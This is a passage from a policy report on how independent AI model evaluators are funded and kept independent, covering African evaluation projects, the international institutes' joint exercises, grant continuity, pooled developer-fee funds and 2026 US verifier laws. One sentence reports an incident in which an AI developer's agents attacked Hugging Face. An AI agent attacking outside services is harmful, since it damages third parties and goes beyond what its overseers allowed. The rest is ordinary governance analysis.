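| Rwandan review | AI in African universities | African team | None used | For the analysis only |

No team that designed a test without controlling the resources was more than partly independent. Adan and colleagues warn that this link is partly built into their definitions. Their coding rules strengthen the link further, because a team counts as partly independent at best if someone else can withdraw its resources.

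Six African-led teams tested models, and four of them depended on resources that a provider could withdraw. The sample had only 12 projects, chosen because they left good public records, so this proportion may not hold for African evaluation as a whole. None of the eight evaluations with an African evaluator documented all the minimum conditions in AEF-1, although Adan and colleagues think few academic evaluations anywhere would.

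The Barcelona study shows that hardware isn't always the obstacle. Researchers in Spain designed the test and did the analysis on a single consumer graphics card. Hospitals in five African countries provided scans from 120 patients, and the paper names ten people at African institutions as co-authors for collecting images.

### Kenya and Canada in the joint exercises

To see whether poverty alone explained the pattern, Adan and colleagues also recorded what each institute in the international network did in the network's three joint exercises. Ten institutes could take part in each of the first two exercises and nine in the third, which makes 29 records. Seven are blank because the report on the first exercise names only the American, British and Singaporean institutes, which led it. The table gives the main roles in the 19 records from the second and third exercises.

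| Institute | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran the language tests | Led and ran the tests on data leaks and fraud |
| UK | Led and ran the cyber tests | Led and ran the cyber tests |
| Japan | Helped to lead the language tests and ran some itself | Worked on Japanese replies |
| Australia | Ran its own tests in Mandarin | Ran cyber tests and added measures |
| France | Supplied a cyber benchmark | Wrote new tasks and ran variations |
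| South Korea | Worked on Korean replies | Ran variations |
| EU AI Office | Commented | Ran cyber tests |
| US | Commented | Did not take part |
| Canada | Worked on Cantonese and Farsi replies | Worked on Farsi replies |
| Kenya | Worked on Kiswahili replies | Wrote new tasks and worked on Kiswahili replies |

Every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it. Kenya's role grew between the last two exercises. In February 2025 it marked and analysed the Kiswahili replies, and in July it also wrote ten new tasks, along with the tools agents would need for them. Of the four non-lead institutes that helped design the July exercise, only Kenya is not recorded as running a model. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks and supplied the scoring method.

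Canada is a rich country but played a similar role, so national income alone can't explain who ran the tests. Canadian staff translated, marked and analysed replies in Cantonese and Farsi and helped study the cyber results, but no report shows them running a model.

The documents don't show whether Canada and Kenya wanted to run models. Both may have agreed to specialise in languages, which would be a reasonable way to share the work. A report may also describe its leaders' contributions more fully than those of other members. The interviews Adan and colleagues plan would be better evidence on both points.

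### Money, remit or control

An empty cell in the grid can have three causes, and a larger budget fixes only one of them. A funder can usually identify the cause by asking what the evaluator would do with twice the budget.

SAfriSenti's team designed its own test and needed nobody's permission to continue, but it had too little money and relied on volunteers to label the tweets. CAISI is also short of money, with about $15 million for tasks that IFP estimates would cost $84 million.

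Missing languages are among the cheapest gaps to fill this way. Suppose a funder already has 200 written tasks. If a translator spends an hour adapting each task, and two native speakers each spend ten minutes marking one reply to it, the work takes about 267 hours. At $50 an hour, that costs roughly $13,000 per language, about 1% of the cost of the new agent test priced earlier. Agent tests would cost more to adapt, because somebody would also have to adapt the websites and tools.

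AISI has the money and staff to test models for bias, but ministers have told it not to focus on the subject, so doubling its budget would not fill this gap in coverage. In a statement on the UK Parliament website, the technology secretary said his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance and a scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

That scheme supports ways of reducing bias, which is different from regularly testing leading models for it. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected when ministers cut bias from AISI's scope, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. His objection is fair as long as no other public body has the task of testing for bias.

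To fill each empty cell, a minister has to name an institution to do the work and give it a budget. In Britain, the Centre for AI Measurement could take on bias testing if the government added it to the contract. This would take some negotiation, but the public would then know who was responsible if nobody did the tests.

More money alone would not have let Kenya run its own tasks in July 2025, because its team had no arrangement giving it direct access to the models and a say in the scoring. Running each of ten tasks three times, at the 525,000 tokens per run used in the earlier cost example, would take about 16 million tokens, or less than $160 for each model at $10 per million. Kenya would also have needed staff to operate the software, but it already had a permanent team.

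Adan and colleagues propose that in future exercises each participant should lead work on at least one kind of harm or group of tasks, including how to score it, and have its own computing and model access. Written agreements would last for several years. Organisers would check automated judges in every language, and participants could publish separately and keep using the tools they had helped to build. Kenya's role in July only partly met these conditions on design, adequacy and independence. It did not meet the condition on resources, and there is no public information on how long its access would last.

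These terms would make the exercises harder to run. Singapore's platform gave every language the same settings, and the results of ten institutes with ten set-ups would be hard to compare. A reasonable compromise is for the leader to run a common set of tasks while each participant runs and scores one set of its own. The participants could then rerun a sample of the common tasks to check the leader's work.

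Public funding can give research teams back the control they lose when they rely on a company's free credits. A modest public grant could have replaced Uhura's credits from OpenAI, as long as the funder let the team choose the models.

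## Keeping evaluators funded over time

A public grant pays for testing only until it runs out. Developers keep releasing models after that, and somebody has to keep testing them.

### What ends with a grant

An evaluator whose funding is running out usually loses staff first. An engineer with four months left on a contract will start looking for another job, and AI companies pay well. Whoever leaves takes knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as which tasks an agent can cheat on and which strange results came from a broken tool.

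Keeping a team together between grants is expensive. AISI took 24 weeks to choose the winners of its Systemic Safety Grants. If a team's money ran out on the day such a round opened, paying four engineers until the decision, at Arcadia Impact's rate of £120,000 a year each, would cost about £220,000, which is more than the scheme's largest grant of £200,000.

The tests also go out of date. Leading AI companies each release a new model about every two months, according to a figure that Kalkar and colleagues cite, so a 12-month grant covers about six releases from each company. Without a team to write harder tasks and repair the software, a test may be too easy or may no longer run by the time a second grant begins.

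Comparisons between old and new models are hard to recover after an evaluator loses its funding. Suppose one team scores a model at 40% and loses its grant, and a year later a new team with a better set-up scores the next model at 55%. To find out how much of the gain comes from the set-up, the new team has to rerun the old model. If it now scores 50%, only five of the 15 points come from the new model. But developers regularly withdraw old models, and if nobody reran this one in time, the new team can't separate the two effects. A funder that changes evaluators should therefore pay both teams for a month or two of overlap.

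### Four ways to pay for continuity

| Source of money | Who usually chooses the evaluator | What can interrupt the money |
|---|---|---|
| Standing public budget | The government | A cut, a new remit or a late spending law |
| Repeated grants | The funder's panel | The end of any grant |
| Commercial market | The company under assessment | The loss of a customer |
| Compulsory fee on developers | Whoever the law names | Repeal, or the failure of a large payer |

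A standing budget is the simplest way to keep a team together, because it pays for permanent posts. AISI and Kenya's institute both have permanent teams. But lawmakers still decide the funding each year, as CAISI's unfinished budget shows, and the evaluator remains close to ministers.

Repeated grants leave evaluators more independent of ministers and let a funder drop a weak team. But a team always has a renewal to worry about, and continuity was the condition that the African projects studied by Adan and colleagues most often lacked. A funder can reduce this problem by deciding early. If it reviews a three-year grant at the end of the second year, a team that isn't renewed has 12 months to find other money or hand over its work. The funder gives up some flexibility because it has to commit money a year ahead.

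### Britain's plan for an assurance market

A team with paying customers does not need a grant. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) is a plan to help the market for AI assurance grow. It reports that the British sector has more than 524 companies and about 12,500 workers, and that its gross value added (its contribution to the economy) was £1.01 billion in 2024. The government thinks that contribution could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to the wider use of AI disappear, which would take growth of about 30% a year for 11 years.

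We can learn little about independent testing from these numbers, because third-party firms make up a fairly small part of the market. Customers struggle to tell good firms from bad ones. No organisation accredited by UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service, issues any of the existing certificates in AI assurance. According to a World Privacy Forum report cited in the roadmap, as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. Assurance firms have trouble finding staff with the right mix of technical and legal skills, and customers often withhold information the firms need.

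The government considered three ways to raise quality: certify the people who do the work, certify the methods they use, or accredit their firms. It chose to start with people. Technical standards for AI are still developing, so certifying a method might give the false impression that experts agree. Certification can also be too slow and expensive for small firms. In cybersecurity, approval under one international scheme took six months to a year on average.

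This caution is reasonable, but it does not address auditors' financial dependence on developers. A well-qualified auditor can still work for a firm that gets most of its income from one developer.

Progress has been slow. The roadmap promised a consortium to prepare the new profession, and techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) announced its launch nine months later, in June 2026. BCS, the professional body for computing, chairs the consortium, which in its first year is to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills that assurance work requires and list the information that assurers need from clients. A certification scheme, probably beginning with auditors, would follow. techUK, a trade association whose members build, buy and use AI, leads the consortium's industry advisory group. Evaluators will need to balance the group's advice on information access,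 because some of techUK's members would have to share the information.

Demand for assurance may grow faster than the profession that provides it. According to techUK, investors already ask for evidence of assurance and insurers take it into account. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who now runs a non-profit that promotes AI audits, expects insurers and large business customers to push developers towards audits (Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026)).

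Customers such as insurers could pay evaluators for years, which few grant schemes can promise. But an insurer wants to know about the risk it covers and has no reason to publish what it learns, so the public may get little evidence from the tests it funds. It is also unlikely to pay for a test in Kiswahili unless its clients need one.

### When a company picks its own tester

Credit ratings show what can go wrong when the party being assessed pays the evaluator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold securities paid rating agencies to grade them. As Kalkar and colleagues recount, a bank that did not get the top grade from one agency could take its business to another. The agencies gave top grades to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those grades. When the housing market collapsed, the securities lost their value.

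Developers that shop around for evaluators can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three evaluators each have a 20% chance of missing a serious fault in a model, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that hires one of them has a 20% chance of getting a clean report on the faulty model. If it hires all three and publishes only the best report, the chance rises to about 49% (1 − 0.8³). Requiring developers to disclose every evaluation they commission would remove most of this advantage.

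The comparison with AI is imperfect. A top credit rating had immediate cash value because it made a security easier to sell. A favorable AI evaluation is usually worth less, so the pressure on evaluators is probably weaker today. It would grow if a law required developers to pass an audit. AI developers can also refuse a strict evaluator access to the next model, a power that has no parallel in the banks' example.

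Developers can become hard to replace as funders, too. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR ran the analysis on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. The credits were worth more than any grant from AISI's Challenge Fund. A public funder that wants independent investigations of incidents needs to set aside money for them.

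Leading developers and the Trump administration have nonetheless endorsed self-regulation in their voluntary accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit from stricter rules about who may provide it, but her question is fair.

### A compulsory pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues want developers to pay for evaluation without choosing the evaluator. A law would require developers to pay a fee in advance, based on how much evaluation work their models create and how difficult it is. Companies that use other firms' AI would contribute later, as evaluation expanded to cover them.

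An oversight body would decide which independent verification organisations are good enough to do the work. A fund administrator, inside that body but with separate governance, would collect the fees and hire the evaluators. Neither developers nor evaluators could help govern it. Each job would go through these steps:

1. Qualified evaluators bid by submitting a plan that states the question, the methods and the information they need.
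2. A committee whose members serve fixed terms checks the bids for expertise and security, and compares prices only among those that pass.
3. The developer can object if the chosen evaluator has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it can't pick a replacement.
4. The administrator pays as the evaluator completes agreed stages of the work, whatever the result.

Evaluators would not earn more for finding more faults either, because such a bonus would distort their findings as much as one for favorable results.

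The administrator would divide the money among five accounts:

- **Core verification** pays for evaluations of particular systems and for monitoring them.
- **The protected reserve** pays for repeat tests, retests after a repair and work on incidents. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto this work.
- **Shared methods and new entrants** gives open, time-limited grants for reusable tests, training and checks of evaluators' skills.
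- **Public reporting** pays for collecting and publishing findings from many evaluations.
- **Administration and oversight** covers assignments, security, appeals and financial audits.

The reserve is the plan's best protection because it pays for a second opinion that the people with the most to lose can't block. It could also have covered METR's $400,000.

The plan gives individual evaluators less continuity. The fund would last, but a team would have to win every job separately, and rotation could send the next version of a model to a team with a different set-up. The third account would pay to maintain shared tests, but only through time-limited grants, which brings back the original problem. The administrator could instead give a few teams multi-year contracts and pay other teams to repeat a sample of their work. Kalkar and colleagues leave open how much money should go into each account,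 which would decide whether shared tests survive.

### A clearinghouse with an opt-in fee

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar intermediary, but companies would choose whether to join and pay. A federal clearinghouse would accredit and oversee auditing firms, assign them to audits and help finance new ones.

In the memo, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, so Congress should have agencies oversee private auditors. By the same reasoning, a federal clearinghouse that assigns audits could also come under political pressure. Partly for this reason, Kalkar and colleagues would allow their oversight body to be outside government.

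An opt-in fee should be easier to get through Congress, because companies that dislike it can stay out. But companies with something to hide have the most reason to stay out, so the scheme would need to reward joining, such as with some protection in court or a preference in government purchasing.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* gives industry a larger role than Kalkar and colleagues do. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from companies and civil society, much as the Meridian Institute initially ran the AI Safety Fund, which is backed by developers and philanthropists. Companies' advice is useful because their engineers know where models are likely to fail. Kalkar and colleagues would also accept technical advice, but would give companies no vote on who gets the money.

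### A $50 million fund with one large payer

Few companies build the most advanced models, so one of them could easily become a fund's main supporter. At IFP's figure of about $454,000 per person, a fund that collects $50 million a year, 60% of it from one company, could support around 110 people. If payment is voluntary and that company stops contributing, the remaining $20 million would support about 44.

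Fixed costs would make the cut to evaluations steeper than the cut to the total budget. If administration, public reporting and shared tests cost $12 million a year, the money left for evaluations falls from $38 million to $8 million, a cut of almost 80%. The fund would have less work without the departed company's models to test, but those are probably the models the public would most want it to test. The company can also gain influence without leaving, because everyone at the fund knows that 66 jobs depend on the company's money.

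If the fee is compulsory, the company still owes its $30 million after a bad report. It could avoid the fee by going out of business or by persuading legislators to change the law. If it went bankrupt, the other companies would have to pay two and a half times as much to keep the fund at $50 million.

A reserve would help, but if the fund saved 10% of its income each year, it would take six years to save enough to cover one year without its largest payer. Getting money in advance would protect the fund sooner. Meta finances its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, through an irrevocable trust that initially received $130 million over six years. Meta can't take that money back, but the board still depends on the company to add more.

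Public money would also reduce the risk. If the government paid half of the $50 million and the company paid 60% of the rest, the company would be paying $15 million. If it left, $35 million would remain.

### Auditors, drug reviewers and air pollution

The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is the best precedent for a compulsory fee. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, to oversee the firms that audit public companies. Public companies and securities dealers have to pay for the board, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, supervises it.

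The PCAOB is only a partial precedent for the two AI proposals. Public companies still hire and pay their own auditors, and the compulsory fee funds only the checks on the auditors' work. The PCAOB therefore offers no evidence about what happens when a neutral body assigns the auditor. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is a closer precedent because it can appoint an expert to review a financial firm and make the firm pay. But it does this to address particular concerns, whereas an AI fund would assign evaluators routinely. An AI fund would also have a handful of large payers, compared with the PCAOB's thousands, and its methods would be much less settled than the accounting rules behind the work the PCAOB inspects.

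The 2002 law also bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, a rule that is easier to copy. Kalkar and colleagues would likewise stop evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the developers they assess.

Drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) reviews since 1992. The fee is hard to avoid because a company can't sell a new drug without approval. No US agency has to approve an AI model before its release, so an AI fee would need another penalty for not paying. An AI fund would also differ by paying outsiders to run new tests, whereas FDA reviewers mostly examine trials that the drug company ran.

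Drug fees also show how payers can keep some influence. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates the terms with the industry, including target times for reviews. Developers already give some AI evaluators too little time, so a fee law for AI should let the evaluator or the fund set the timetable.

The Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry share the cost of the Health Effects Institute, which studies how air pollution affects health. One expert committee oversees its research and another reviews the results, both independently of the sponsors and of each other. This arrangement would suit slower AI research, such as whether high scores on a chemistry test predict real danger. It would suit urgent tests less well, because evaluators need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, while scientists can measure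 air pollution without a carmaker's. The institute's sponsors also have opposing interests, as regulator and regulated, and a government that promotes its own AI companies would be less able to balance the industry's influence.

### The 2026 laws on licensed verifiers

American legislators have begun to write rules for independent verification organisations, but have provided very little money for them.

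| Law or proposal | Main requirement | Money |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | The state writes rules for designating verifiers by January 2028 | No appropriation; the company under assessment may pay |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | The state runs a pilot with up to five verifiers | None mentioned in the official summary |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 | Developers pay the auditor and the state's administrative costs |
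| Great American AI Act (draft) | Verifiers licensed by CAISI audit developers twice a year | Would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI |
| FRONTIER AI Act (bill) | Licensed verifiers assess very large developers every six months | None mentioned in Kalkar and colleagues' summary |

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. In the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the January 2028 deadline applies to the rules for choosing verifiers, so the first approvals could come later. Developers don't have to use a verifier, but those that do may pay market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors.

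Earlier drafts of the law had stronger funding provisions and incentives. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that one draft would have let the state cover its costs by charging verifiers fees, and another would have required courts to presume that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care. The final law includes neither provision. An audit counts as relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle it, so developers have less reason to buy one. Leaving out the presumption also protects victims better, because a certificate could be wrong.

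Connecticut's pilot is also voluntary. Its Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five verifiers, and companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the model behind such schemes, in which government sets the safety goals, licensed experts check whether a system meets them, and companies opt in to gain trust and legal clarity. Fathom campaigns for this model and sponsored the California bill. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) mentions up to $250,000 for registering hotels and motels in its summary, but no money for the pilot.

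Illinois is the only one of the three states to guarantee demand. Its law applies to developers that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, the auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. Developers must also pay a fee to share the state's costs of administering the law. But each developer chooses and pays its own auditor. The bill bars either side from having a financial interest in the other, yet an auditor could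 still hope for next year's contract. The auditor checks whether the developer follows the law and its own published safety plan, and might do so without testing a model.

The two federal proposals would create more work for verifiers, but neither is law. The $100 million in the Great American AI Act draft is meant for CAISI, not for the verifiers it would license.

California can still improve its scheme without new legislation, because the state agency has not yet written its rules on conflicts of interest. The scheme already requires verifiers to report relevant changes in their funding sources each year. The agency could also make them publish the share of their income that comes from each developer, and refuse to designate any verifier that gets more than a quarter of its income from one company. New verifiers would need a few years' exemption from this limit, because their first customer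 will often provide most of their income.
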